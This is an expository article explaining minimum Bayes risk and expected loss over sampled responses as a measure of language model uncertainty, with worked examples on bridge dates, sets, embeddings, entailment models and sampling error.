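# Expected loss over sampled responses as a measure of uncertainty in language models

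## What it means to measure uncertainty by expected loss

Expected loss over sampled responses measures how uncertain a language model's answer to a question is. A model can give different answers when asked the same question several times, and the spread of those answers is a clue to how far anyone should rely on them. To calculate the expected loss, one first decides how bad it would be to give one answer when another is right, then averages that badness over the model's own answers. Unlike a simple count of how often the answers agree, this score rises only a little when answers differ harmlessly and a lot when the difference would be disastrous.

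The idea is much older than language models. It comes from statistical decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. It applies to language models with few changes if we treat a model's varying answers as a probability distribution.

### Sampling from a model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and a random draw picks one. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, write the probability of a complete response s to a prompt x as the product of the probabilities at each step:

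p(s | x) = p(first token | x) × p(second token | first token, x) × … × p(last token | all earlier tokens, x)

Suppose a model answers a question about a date with two tokens, "19" and "32". If "19" has probability 0.99 and "32" then has probability 0.61, the model will answer "1932" with a probability of about 0.60, or about six times in ten runs. These probabilities depend on settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the most likely tokens dominate, so the definitions below assume that the user has fixed those settings.

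Different strings, such as "1932" and "It opened in 1932", can give the same answer. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) therefore map each string to the form the task requires, here a year, and add up the probabilities of all strings that map to the same answer. This gives the response distribution, p(y | x), which is the probability of each possible answer y to the prompt x. A sampled response is one random draw from this distribution.

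### Loss, expected loss and the best answer

A loss L(a, y) is a number that measures how bad it is to answer a when the right answer is y. Right-or-wrong loss is 0 if a and y agree and 1 if they do not. When the answers are numbers, one might prefer the absolute error |a − y| or the squared error (a − y)². Translation researchers usually start with a similarity score between two texts and negate it to get a loss.

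Nobody knows the right answer at the moment of asking, so L(a, y) is not available. The method puts the response distribution in the place of the missing truth. The expected loss of an answer a is its average loss if the right answer were itself a random draw from the response distribution:

R(a) = Σ_y p(y | x) · L(a, y)

The Bayes-optimal answer, written â, is the allowed answer that makes R(a) smallest, and the minimum Bayes risk is the value R(â) that it achieves. This last number is the uncertainty score. The sum runs over every answer the model could possibly give, which is far too many to list, so in practice one draws M responses y₁, …, y_M and uses the plain average:

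R(a) ≈ (1/M) · [L(a, y₁) + … + L(a, y_M)]

Many systems report a single sampled response without searching for the best answer. Their expected loss is the average of R(a) over sampled answers a, which is the expected loss between two independently sampled responses. This average pairwise loss is always at least as large as the minimum Bayes risk.

### One set of answers, several uncertainties

Suppose a user asks a model "In what year did the bridge open?" ten times and gets 1932 six times, 1933 three times and 1982 once.

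Under right-or-wrong loss, the expected loss of answering with a given year is the share of samples that give a different year. That share is 0.4 for 1932, 0.7 for 1933 and 0.9 for 1982, so the best answer is 1932 and the minimum Bayes risk is 0.4.

Under absolute error, the best answer is the median of the samples, because moving the reported year away from the median takes it further from at least half of them. The median is again 1932. Six samples match it, three are off by one year and one is off by fifty, so the risk is (3 × 1 + 50) / 10 = 5.3 years. The single 1982 sample contributes 5.0 of those 5.3 years.

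Squared error also changes the best answer, which is now the mean, 1937.3, a year the model never gave. Its risk is 222.2 squared years, or a root-mean-square error of 14.9 years. Hardly anyone would want 1937.3 as the opening date of a bridge, which is a reason to doubt that squared error describes what the user cares about. If the user allows only years that appear among the samples, the best answer is 1933, with a risk of 240.7, compared with 250.3 for the much more frequent 1932. The definition therefore has to specify which answers are allowed.

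Suppose the user asks about a second bridge and the ten answers split evenly between 1932 and 1933. The table compares the two bridges and also includes logarithmic loss, which is for people who report probabilities instead of a single year.

| Loss | Best answer, first bridge | Minimum Bayes risk, first bridge | Minimum Bayes risk, second bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1932 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
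| Absolute error | 1932 | 5.3 years | 0.5 years |
| Squared error | 1937.3 | 222.2 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic loss | 60%, 30% and 10% on the three years | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The model's answer about the second bridge is more uncertain for a quiz that accepts only the exact year, but its answer about the first is ten times as uncertain as the second for a historian who needs the right decade. Both assessments of the samples are correct, and they differ because different errors matter in each case.

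### Choosing a loss fixes an uncertainty measure

The bridge is an instance of a general result. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, studied experimenters who collect data until their uncertainty falls to a set level, and who therefore need to measure it. He held that the measure should depend on what they mean to do with their knowledge. If the available actions and their losses can be listed, the loss function should determine the uncertainty function. A. Philip Dawid developed this idea in a 1998 technical report. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call the smallest expected loss that any action achieves under a distribution its generalised entropy. Familiar measures of spread are special cases of this quantity.

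If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the expected loss of an answer a is 1 − p(a), where p(a) is the probability the model gives to a. The most probable answer has the smallest expected loss, and that loss, 1 minus the largest probability, is the uncertainty.

For squared error, let m be the mean of the response distribution and split the error into two parts, a − y = (a − m) + (m − y). Squaring and averaging over y gives

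E[(a − y)²] = (a − m)² + E[(m − y)²]

because the cross term contains the average of m − y, which is zero. Only the first term depends on a, and it vanishes at a = m. What remains is the variance.

For logarithmic loss, the report is a whole distribution q, and the loss when y turns out to be right is −log q(y), which is large if q gave y a small probability. The expected loss splits again:

E[−log q(y)] = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

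The first term does not depend on q. It is the Shannon entropy of p, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The second term is never negative. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] ≤ Σ [q(y) − p(y)] ≤ 0, and the second term is the negative of the first sum. The second term is zero when q = p, so the best report is p itself and the minimum expected loss is the entropy of p.

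The last proof shows that entropy is the minimum risk of one specific task, stating probabilities, which suggests that it is not a neutral default. Entropy also doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are. If the stray answer about the first bridge had been 1934 instead of 1982, the entropy would still be 0.90, but the minimum risk under absolute error would drop from 5.3 years to 0.5.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, restate the result for machine learning and credit the variance and entropy cases to Dawid's report. They object that researchers often treat the choice of uncertainty measure as a matter of taste. They argue that the loss determines the measure, and that people who face different decisions have no reason to use the same one.

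Whatever the loss, these measures are concave, meaning that a mixture of two distributions has an uncertainty at least as large as the average of their separate uncertainties. This is because a single answer chosen for the mixture cannot do better on either part than that part's own best answer. For example, if one model always replies 1932 and another always replies 1982, each has zero risk under absolute error, but an equal mixture of their answers has a risk of 25 years. Conversely, Grünwald and Dawid show that, under some regularity conditions, any concave function of a distribution, including any new uncertainty score of this kind, is the minimum expected loss of some decision problem.

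### From choosing translations to scoring uncertainty

Engineers used expected loss to choose language outputs for two decades before anyone proposed it as a general uncertainty score for language models. The technique, minimum Bayes risk decoding, appeared in speech recognition in 2000. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied it to translation. For each Chinese sentence, their system generated 1,000 candidate English translations, and they picked the one with the smallest expected loss against the whole list, a sort of consensus translation. Picking the most probable candidate is the special case where the loss counts each translation as simply right or wrong. Kumar and Byrne considered that loss too harsh for translation because it penalizes a good translation that differs from the reference in one word as heavily as a useless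 one.

Earlier versions of minimum Bayes risk decoding took their candidates from a search for probable outputs. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, were the first to test a version that uses random samples, according to Müller and Sennrich (2021) in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*. Eikema and Aziz had observed that neural translation models spread their probability over many candidates, often with no clear favourite, although the candidates have a good deal in common with a correct translation. The single most probable output is then a poor guide, and an average over samples makes better use of what the model has learned.

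Users of chat models have met this technique as self-consistency, in which the model works through a problem several times and the user keeps the most frequent final answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this majority vote is minimum Bayes risk decoding with right-or-wrong loss on the final answer. For the first bridge, the most frequent answer is 1932, and the minimum Bayes risk is 0.4, the share of samples that gave a different answer.

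All this work used expected losses to rank candidates, and the size of the smallest one was a by-product. *Quality Estimation Using Minimum Bayes Risk* (Naskar, Deutsch and Freitag, 2023) came close to giving it a use of its own. It combined an evaluator translation system with a similarity metric to estimate the quality of translations that have no human reference. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024; AISTATS 2025) then proposed the minimum Bayes risk itself as a general uncertainty score for free-form text, with a loss based on a similarity measure.

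Wang and Holmes do not present the mathematics as new outside language modelling. They argue for the score on the grounds that earlier work compared responses pairwise and then tried many ways of condensing the comparisons into one number, with little basis for choosing among them. Semantic entropy, the entropy of the response distribution after grouping answers with the same meaning, had started that line of work. Under decision theory, there is only one way to condense the comparisons once the loss and the system's rule for picking its answer are known. The score should be the minimum Bayes risk if the system reports its best answer, and the average pairwise loss if it reports one random sample. For the first bridge under right-or-wrong loss, these are 0.4 and 0.54. The argument is sound, but it mostly replaces the choice of how to condense the comparisons with the choice of a loss, and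 the score is useful only if that loss is right.

### A subjective measure

The method uses the response distribution in place of the unknown right answer, which needs justification. Kumar and Byrne wrote their formula with the true distribution of human-quality translations, but nobody has that distribution, so they used a statistical model instead. Wang and Holmes explicitly assume that, without further evidence, the response distribution is the best available belief about the right answer. The hypothesis that large language models approximate Bayesian inference, the textbook way of updating beliefs on evidence, might support this assumption. Wang and Holmes do not insist on that hypothesis, because they consider it enough that the user has no better model of the answer.

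The minimum Bayes risk is therefore subjective, because it is the loss to expect if the response distribution is correct. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the same point about Bayes-optimal actions in general, which are optimal relative to a set of beliefs, whether or not those beliefs match reality. A model that answers 1982 ten times out of ten has a minimum Bayes risk of zero under every loss in the table, but its answer may still be wrong by 50 years. Only experiments can show whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted losses match observed losses on average. Wang and Holmes concede that a cruder score may work better when the model is badly calibrated.

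One guarantee does not depend on trusting the model. Tomov and colleagues consider a question with a single right answer t and a loss that is the same in both directions. The sampled responses then miss t by R(t) on average, and R(t) cannot be smaller than the minimum R(â). In the example, whatever year the bridge opened, at most six of the ten responses can be right, and their average distance from the true year is at least 5.3 years. A high score therefore proves that the average loss of the sampled responses is high, though one very bad response can account for most of it. If the bridge did open in 1932, six of the ten responses are exactly right, three miss by a year, and the single response of 1982 causes nearly all of the error. The reported answer, 1932, would then be correct despite the high score. A low score does not prove that the responses are close to the right answer.

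Researchers commonly distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can be removed with more information or a better model, as when checking the city archive would settle the year of the bridge. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because several answers are valid or the outcome is random, as when a user asks for the name of a river in France or the result of tomorrow's coin toss. The minimum Bayes risk includes both, and isolating the epistemic part takes more than a single batch of samples from one prompt.

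## Choosing the loss and the form in which answers are compared

Before drawing any samples, a user must choose the form in which to compare answers and the loss between two answers in that form. In the bridge example the first choice was easy, because every response contained a year. Most responses are sentences or longer texts, and a loss between two sentences is much harder to define than a loss between two years.

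### From text to a task form

Tomov and colleagues map strings to task forms for many kinds of answers besides years. "Eight and a half million" becomes the number 8,500,000, and "Canada and Mexico" becomes a set of two countries. A summary becomes a graph, here a collection of relations between named things, such as "Paris, is capital of, France". A translation becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

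The mapping discards information, so it partly determines what counts as an error before a loss is chosen. Once a response is reduced to the label "Canberra", no loss can penalise a false claim elsewhere in the response.

If the prompt can dictate the format of the answer, a few rules are enough to do the mapping, for instance a short program that reads the first number in the text. Otherwise a second model does the mapping. For questions with several answers, Tomov and colleagues gave each response to gpt-4.1-mini with instructions to list only the items the response states explicitly, split lists joined by commas or "and", merge synonyms, and write "I don't know" if there are none. They extracted graphs with a tool named KGGen. For questions with a single answer, they used an entailment model, a network trained to decide whether one text implies another, to group responses that give the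 same answer.

A user can also skip the mapping and have a language model, called a judge model, read two whole responses and rate how well they agree. The loss then comes directly from this rating. Wang and Holmes did this for question answering, using gpt-4o-mini to rate how consistent one response was with another as an answer to the question.

The main advantage of a task form is that the loss is a short formula anyone can inspect. The Bayes-optimal answer often has a formula too, so a user can compute it from the samples even if none of them contains it. With a judge model, the practical option is to pick the best of the sampled responses.

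| Form | Loss | Bayes-optimal answer | Minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 if equal, 1 if not | Most frequent label | 1 minus its share |
| Number | Absolute error | Median | Average distance from the median |
| Number | Squared error | Mean | Variance |
| Set | Hamming distance | Every element found in at least half the samples | Sum of the minority shares |
| Graph | Hamming distance on relations | Every relation found in at least half the samples | Sum of the minority shares |
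| Embedding of length 1 | Cosine distance | Mean, rescaled to length 1 | 1 minus the length of the mean |

Tomov and colleagues also treat answers that are themselves probability distributions, which matter mainly for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Labels and numbers

Right-or-wrong loss, under which the most frequent label wins, suits names of capitals. It is a poor choice for labels that have an order.

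*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts how many stars a customer gave a product. The model assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five stars. Under right-or-wrong loss, the best prediction is five stars, with an expected loss of 0.6. Under absolute error, the best prediction is three stars, the median, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 stars, compared with 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.8 for five stars.

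Lukasik and colleagues tested the median of 16 samples per review on 1,500 Amazon reviews, using three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model. Its average error was 0.474 stars for the smallest model, 0.285 for the middle one and 0.291 for the largest, compared with 0.495, 0.301 and 0.294 for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The gain is small and nearly disappears for the largest model. When samples hardly differ, most losses lead to the same answer, so the choice of loss matters mainly on prompts where the samples disagree.

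### Sets and graphs

The Hamming distance between two sets is the number of elements that are in one set but not in the other. To find the best answer, let q_k be the share of samples that contain element k. If the answer includes k, it is wrong about k in a share 1 − q_k of the samples. If it leaves k out, it is wrong in a share q_k. The expected loss adds up one such term for each element, and the terms do not affect one another, so one can minimise each separately. The best answer includes k when q_k is at least one half, and the risk that remains is

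R(â) = Σ_k min(q_k, 1 − q_k)

Tomov and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question "Which ocean borders the USA?", for which their reference answer is the Pacific and the Atlantic. If three sampled responses give the sets {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}, each ocean appears in a third of the samples, which is less than half, so the best answer is the empty set. Its risk is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, because it misses one ocean in every sample. Naming only the Pacific gives a loss of 0 against {Pacific} and 2 against each of the others, for a risk of 4/3. Naming all three gives a risk of 2.

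Tomov and colleagues regard the empty set as a way for the system to abstain when it is too uncertain. This makes sense when the question has one right answer and the samples are competing guesses. If a user asks in which ocean a ship sank and the model names three different oceans, abstaining is better than giving an answer with a one-in-three chance of being right. Under Hamming distance, the loss is 2 for a wrong name, 0 for the right name and 1 for the empty set, so a guess is worth making only if it is right at least half the time.

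For the original question, however, the empty set is an artefact of the loss. Two of the three responses are correct but incomplete. Against the reference answer, the empty set has a loss of 2, while the three responses have losses of 1, 1 and 3, an average of 5/3. A user would therefore do better on average by picking a response at random than by using the supposedly optimal answer. The calculation counts every response that omits the Atlantic as evidence against it, although the model may have stopped after one name because the question uses the singular "ocean". A simple way to check whether the responses really disagree is to ask for a complete list and see whether the model still gives a different single ocean each time.

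Users can also change the loss to penalize omissions and false inclusions differently. Suppose the penalty is u for leaving out a correct element and v for including a false one. Including element k then has an expected loss of (1 − q_k)·v and omitting it has an expected loss of q_k·u, so the best answer includes k when q_k ≥ v / (u + v). With equal penalties, the threshold is one half. If a missing ocean is three times as bad as a false one, the threshold falls to one quarter and the best answer names all three oceans. In a list of drugs that a patient must avoid, an omission is probably much worse than a needless warning, so it would be a mistake to use the Hamming distance, which penalizes both equally.

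Another option is the F1 score, which combines the share of an answer's elements that are correct with the share of the correct elements that the answer includes. It equals twice the number of shared elements divided by the total size of the two sets. With 1 − F1 as the loss, naming one of the three sampled oceans has an expected loss of 2/3, naming two has 5/9, and naming all three has 1/2. The empty set has a loss of 1, the highest possible, even though it is the best answer under Hamming distance for the same samples. The F1 loss has no rule for the best answer as simple as the one for Hamming distance, because its value depends on all the elements together, but Tomov and colleagues point to an existing algorithm that finds it.

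Graphs work the same way as sets, with relations as the elements. Suppose a user samples ten summaries of an article. Nine contain the relation "Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris", six contain "Paris, is capital of, France", and two contain a third relation. The best graph contains the first two relations, and its risk is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7.

An answer built this way can be better than any of the samples. Tomov and colleagues tested it on MAQA, a collection of questions with several answers, using 20 samples per question from Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. The average Hamming distance to the reference answer, divided by the size of the reference set, was 0.838 for the sampled response with the smallest expected loss and 0.729 for the set assembled element by element. But assembling the set this way ignores links between elements. If a question asks for exactly two names and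 the samples are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, each name appears in two thirds of the samples, so the best answer under Hamming distance contains all three names. A user who needs exactly two has to restrict the allowed answers to sets of that size.

### Embeddings

To compare embeddings, one usually rescales them to length 1 and uses the cosine distance 1 − a·y, where a·y is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. It equals 1 when the two embeddings are identical, so the distance is then zero. If m is the mean of the sampled embeddings, the expected loss of an embedding a is

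R(a) = (1/M) · Σ_i (1 − a·y_i) = 1 − a·m

Since a has length 1, a·m equals |m|, the length of the mean, times the cosine of the angle between a and m. This is largest when a points in the same direction as m, so the best answer is m/|m| and the minimum Bayes risk is 1 − |m|. If all the samples have the same embedding, |m| is 1 and the risk is 0. If the embeddings point in different directions, they partly cancel, so |m| is smaller and the risk is higher. If they cancel completely, every answer has the same risk of 1.

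The constructed embedding is a list of numbers that can't be read as a translation, so Tomov and colleagues return the sampled translation whose embedding is closest to it. This is also the sample with the lowest expected loss. Returning it loses the benefit of constructing a new answer. For the same Gemma model on Finnish-to-English translation, the constructed embedding was on average 0.124 away from the reference translation's embedding, compared with 0.130 for the best sample. The returned translation scored 0.848 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, the same as an ordinary search for probable outputs.

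The scale of the cosine distance is a more serious problem. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct answers and had a model replace the key fact in each with a false one, for example changing the author of *The Origin of Species* from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. A general-purpose embedding model gave the original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91. Suppose a model names Darwin in half its responses and Wallace in the other half, with that similarity between the two sentences. The squared length of their mean is (1 + 0.91)/2 = 0.955, so |m| is about 0.977 and the minimum Bayes risk is about 0.02. Under right-or-wrong loss on the name, the minimum risk is 0.5. A user could therefore mistake 0.02 for near-certainty when the model's responses are evenly split between two authors.

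### What comparisons of free text overlook

Explanations, advice and many everyday answers do not fit neatly into a label or a set, so users compare the texts directly, mainly using word overlap, entailment, embeddings or judge models.

Word-overlap measures count the words or strings of characters that two texts share. They are quick to compute and transparent, and Wang and Holmes used one of them, chrF, as the similarity score for translations, where the wording itself matters. But they can mislead when a single word determines the answer. The conflicting answers "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital" share three of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6. "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" agree but share only two of nine, an overlap of 0.22. Switching to another word-overlap measure is unlikely to help much. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) compared three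 of them on conversational questions, dialogue summaries and database queries and found broadly the same trends with each.

Entailment models come closer to comparing meaning. The usual rule puts two responses in the same group if each implies the other. Two correct answers can fail this test just because one is more detailed, since the shorter answer does not imply the extra details. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest correct responses to each of 1,000 questions, and an entailment model gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29 out of 1. The average was 0.27 when a full sentence was paired with the bare name it contains.

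Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of the answer to a question, and so gives it every time, but picks among many supporting facts, each sufficient by itself. Hardly any response then implies another, so a score based on entailment is as high as if the model had no information about the answer. With ten such responses in ten separate groups, the minimum Bayes risk under right-or-wrong loss is 0.9 and the semantic entropy is log 10 (about 2.3), the maximum for ten samples. Both are zero if the user compares only the answers.

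*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar problem from its development work. Several responses to a question about the capital of Australia correctly named Canberra but added different details, and the entropy was at or near its maximum. The remedy was to extract the short answer from each response and group only those answers. However, the added details were false, including wrong regions and invented statistics. After extraction, the score correctly reflects agreement on the capital but doesn't detect the fabrications. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the user will do with the rest of the text. Someone who cares about both could add two losses, a large one for a different capital and a small one for each detail that another response contradicts.

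Entailment models also make the opposite mistake and merge answers that differ. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs of short trivia answers and found that 8% were clearly wrong merges. Replacing exact matching with entailment lowered the AUROC of every score based on agreement by 1.1 to 2.6 points on the two trivia tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 (or 50 points) is no better than chance.

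Comparing answers by entailment does more damage when the output is not ordinary prose. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) examined function calls, which are commands in a fixed format that a model sends to other software. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 with entailment and 0.75 with exact matching, although the comparison covers only one model. Two function calls are equivalent if they run the same function with equivalent arguments, and an entailment model has not learned to check that. For very short answers and outputs with a fixed structure, simple matching after standardizing the format is the better starting point.

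Showing the entailment model the question as well as the answers is meant to help it recognize which differences matter, but it can make the model's judgments worse. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that placing each answer in a template with the question lowered entailment scores even for nearly identical answers, apparently because the model had not been trained on text in that format. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that an entailment model that saw only the answers matched human groupings about as well as a large language model judging entailment.

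Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much effort into condensing comparisons between responses into a score and too little into the comparisons themselves. To improve the comparisons, they trained an embedding model on sets of two correct responses and one incorrect response to the same question, pushing the incorrect one away from the others. They then used the model in seven existing uncertainty scores without changing anything else. AUROC improved in 120 of 126 tests, and the average for semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The model reads the question together with each answer, and removing the question lowered AUROC by a little under 0.02.

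This is good evidence that the comparison matters, and it comes from models and datasets that Hoche and colleagues had not used in training. However, their method assumes that all correct responses to a question mean the same thing. For the ocean question, "the Pacific" and "the Atlantic" are different answers, and both are correct. Training on many such questions would teach the model to ignore a difference that a user might care about.

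Judge models are the most flexible option, because a user can tell them in plain words what to ignore. They also seem to be the most accurate. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic methods with human assessments of 450 answers, and the judge models matched the human assessments best. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) also found that judge models generally ranked near the top, as did embedding similarity with a suitable cut-off. Both papers compared a model's answer with a reference answer. Comparing two sampled responses is a similar task, but neither text is known to be correct, and both may be long.

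Cut-offs are a weakness of any method that turns a graded similarity into "same" or "different". In one setting that Ilia and Aziz studied, the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L assessed correctness well with a cut-off of 0.1 but was mediocre with a cut-off of 0.3. Santilli and colleagues found that the best cut-off changes from task to task. An advantage of expected loss over grouping is that it can use the graded similarity directly, without a cut-off. However, its values depend on the arbitrary scale of the similarity score, as the Darwin and Wallace example shows.

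### Recognising a badly chosen loss

Some flaws in a loss are easier to see in the scores than in the formula. One sign is that the prompts with the highest risks are simply those with the longest answers. This can happen under Hamming distance, where the risk can be as high as half the number of different elements in the samples. Suppose a user asks for a list and the model produces 20 items, each appearing in 90% of the samples. The risk is 20 × 0.1 = 2, twice that of the three contradictory oceans, although the list is far more stable.

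In their evaluation, Tomov and colleagues divide the distance by the size of the true set, but that size is unknown for a new question. Dividing the risk by the average size of the sampled sets is a workable substitute. The list then scores 2/18, or 0.11, and the oceans score 1. Word overlap has a related problem, since a long answer shares a smaller fraction of its words with a short one even when the two agree. Santilli and colleagues found that the common version of ROUGE-L depends strongly on response length. A user can check for this dependence by plotting the risk against the average length of the samples.

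When the answers are numbers, the main problem to look for is a single sample that makes the risk huge. *OmniPred* (2024), a study of language models that predict numerical results, found that sampled numbers sometimes include extreme outliers, usually because the model got an exponent or a leading digit wrong. Using the median of the samples instead of the mean cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15 on one group of tasks and made no difference on another that the model had nearly mastered.

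A single outlying response can greatly increase the uncertainty score even when it doesn't change the median. Suppose nine responses put the population of New York at 8.5 million and one puts it at 85 million. The mean is 16.15 million and the root-mean-square error is 23 million. The median is still 8.5 million, but the minimum Bayes risk under absolute error is 7.65 million, all of it from the one outlier. If any error above 1 million is equally useless to the user, the loss should be capped at 1 million, which reduces the risk to 100,000. But if the number is a drug dose, a tenfold error may be what the user fears, and capping the loss would hide it.

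Faulty extraction produces a high risk on prompts where a human reader sees no disagreement. Suppose 18 of 20 summaries state the same relation, nine as "is capital of" and nine as "is the capital city of". If the extraction tool merges the two phrases, the relation has a share of 0.9, belongs in the best graph and adds 0.1 to the risk. If the tool keeps them apart, each has a share of 0.45, so the best graph contains neither, and together they add 0.9 to the risk.

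Responses that contain no answer need their own rule. Lukasik and colleagues mention replacing non-numerical output with a default number such as 0.0. If nine responses give 1932 as the year a bridge opened and the tenth is "I don't know", this default lowers the mean to 1738.8 and produces a risk of 193.2 years under absolute error. Tomov and colleagues discard responses that they cannot convert, which they report is extremely rare with the models they used. Discarding is dangerous when such responses are common, because nine refusals and a single "1932" would have a risk of zero. It is safer to keep "I don't know" as a separate answer and explicitly assign it a loss.

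The hardest fault to notice is a judge model that shares the mistakes of the model it judges. If both confuse two scientists with the same surname, the judge will rate a response about one as consistent with a response about the other, and the expected loss will be low when it should be high. Tests may miss this if the same judge also grades the answers for correctness. Santilli and colleagues warn that errors in the score and the grading would then be correlated, which can make the score look better than it is. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because different models can learn the same misconception from similar training text.

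A person who knows the task can catch many of these faults by reading a few dozen pairs of real responses, rating how bad it would be to give one when the other is right, and comparing those ratings with the computed losses. Researchers seldom do even the simpler check of whether their automatic grading agrees with people. Of the 61 papers with automatic grading in Ilia and Aziz's survey on uncertainty in language generation, only 14 did this.

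## Estimating the expected loss from samples

After choosing a loss, a user has to average it over the model's response distribution, which has too many possible responses to list. Users usually estimate this average from ten or twenty sampled responses. The estimate depends on the number of samples, which average the user takes, and the model's generation settings.

### The procedure and its cost

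1. Fix the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.
2. Draw M responses, each in a fresh conversation. If the model lists ten answers in a single reply, the later ones depend on the earlier ones and are not independent draws.
3. Map each response to the task form, or keep the text if a judge model will compare whole responses.
4. Compute the loss between each answer under consideration and each sampled response.
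5. Average the losses for each answer, and take the smallest average if the system will report its best answer.

Generating M responses takes about M times as much computation as generating one. For free text, the comparisons can take even more, because every sampled response is both a candidate answer and a stand-in for the true answer, which makes M² comparisons. Twenty responses form 190 different pairs, and running an entailment model on each pair in both directions takes 380 evaluations. Tomov and colleagues point out that a task form with a formula for the best answer needs only about M operations. For sets, one counts how many samples contain each element. Scoring a single answer takes M comparisons under any loss.

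### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Under absolute error, the ten answers about the first bridge give an expected loss of 5.3 years for 1932, 5.5 for 1933 and 44.7 for 1982, so the minimum is 5.3 years. The average pairwise loss weights each year's expected loss by its share of the samples, which gives 0.6 × 5.3 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 44.7 = 9.3 years.

The right score depends on how the system picks its answer. Many systems show an answer from a separate run, often by greedy decoding, and should report the expected loss of that answer. If the separate run produces 1982, the score should be 44.7. Reporting the minimum of 5.3 would be a serious mistake because it belongs to an answer the user never sees. Wang and Holmes argued that the minimum suits a system that reports its best answer, and the average pairwise loss suits one that reports a random response. But once that response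 is known, its own expected loss is more informative.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *CoCoA*, using a score that multiplies an answer's uncertainty, based on the model's token probabilities, by its average dissimilarity to the samples. The score performed worse when they replaced the second factor with the average dissimilarity over all pairs of samples. They attribute this to the pairwise average not being specific to the answer being evaluated. They also found that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved 55% of school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, but only 23% with one random response at temperature 1. The gap was much smaller on French-to-English translation, where the COMET score was 0.863 with greedy decoding and 0.819 with a random response. The average pairwise loss describes a system that shows a random response, which on the mathematics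 problems would be far less accurate than one that shows the greedy answer.

The average pairwise loss and the minimum cannot drift arbitrarily far apart if the loss d is a true distance. This means that d is zero only for identical answers, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality d(y, y′) ≤ d(y, a) + d(a, y′), so that a detour through a third answer is never shorter. Absolute error, right-or-wrong loss and Hamming distance all qualify. Let y and y′ be two independent responses, let D be the average of d(y, y′), and suppose that any answer is allowed. No response has a smaller expected loss than the best answer â, so

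D = E[R(y)] ≥ R(â)

Applying the triangle inequality with a detour through â gives

D = E[d(y, y′)] ≤ E[d(y, â)] + E[d(â, y′)] = 2R(â)

The average pairwise loss therefore lies between one and two times the minimum risk. For the bridge, the average pairwise loss is 9.3, which lies between the minimum risk of 5.3 and twice that, 10.6. So the two scores can rank two prompts differently only if the prompts' minimum risks are within a factor of two of each other.

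Squared error is not a true distance, but its average pairwise loss is exactly twice the minimum expected loss, which is the variance. For cosine distance, with m the mean of the sampled embeddings, the average pairwise loss is 1 − |m|² and the minimum is 1 − |m|, so the ratio is 1 + |m|, again between one and two. Steeper losses can exceed this bound. If half the responses are 0 and half are 2, and the loss is the cube of the absolute error, the average pairwise loss is 4, which is four times the expected loss at the midpoint. The bound is not guaranteed for ratings from a judge model unless someone has checked that they behave like a distance.

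### Errors from a limited number of samples

So far we have treated the ten answers as the whole response distribution. In practice they are a small sample from it, so the estimate of expected loss has random error and several systematic errors.

The random error can be as large as the estimate. For the answer 1932, nine of the ten losses are 0 or 1 year and the other is 50 years. Their standard deviation is 15.7 years, so the standard error of their 5.3-year average is 15.7/√10, or about 5 years. Reducing that to one year would take about 250 responses. If the model answers 1982 a tenth of the time, 35% of ten-response batches will not contain it, and the estimated minimum for those batches will be at most 0.5 years. Losses with an upper limit are easier to estimate. Under right-or-wrong loss, the standard error for 1932 is 0.15 with ten responses and 0.05 with a hundred.

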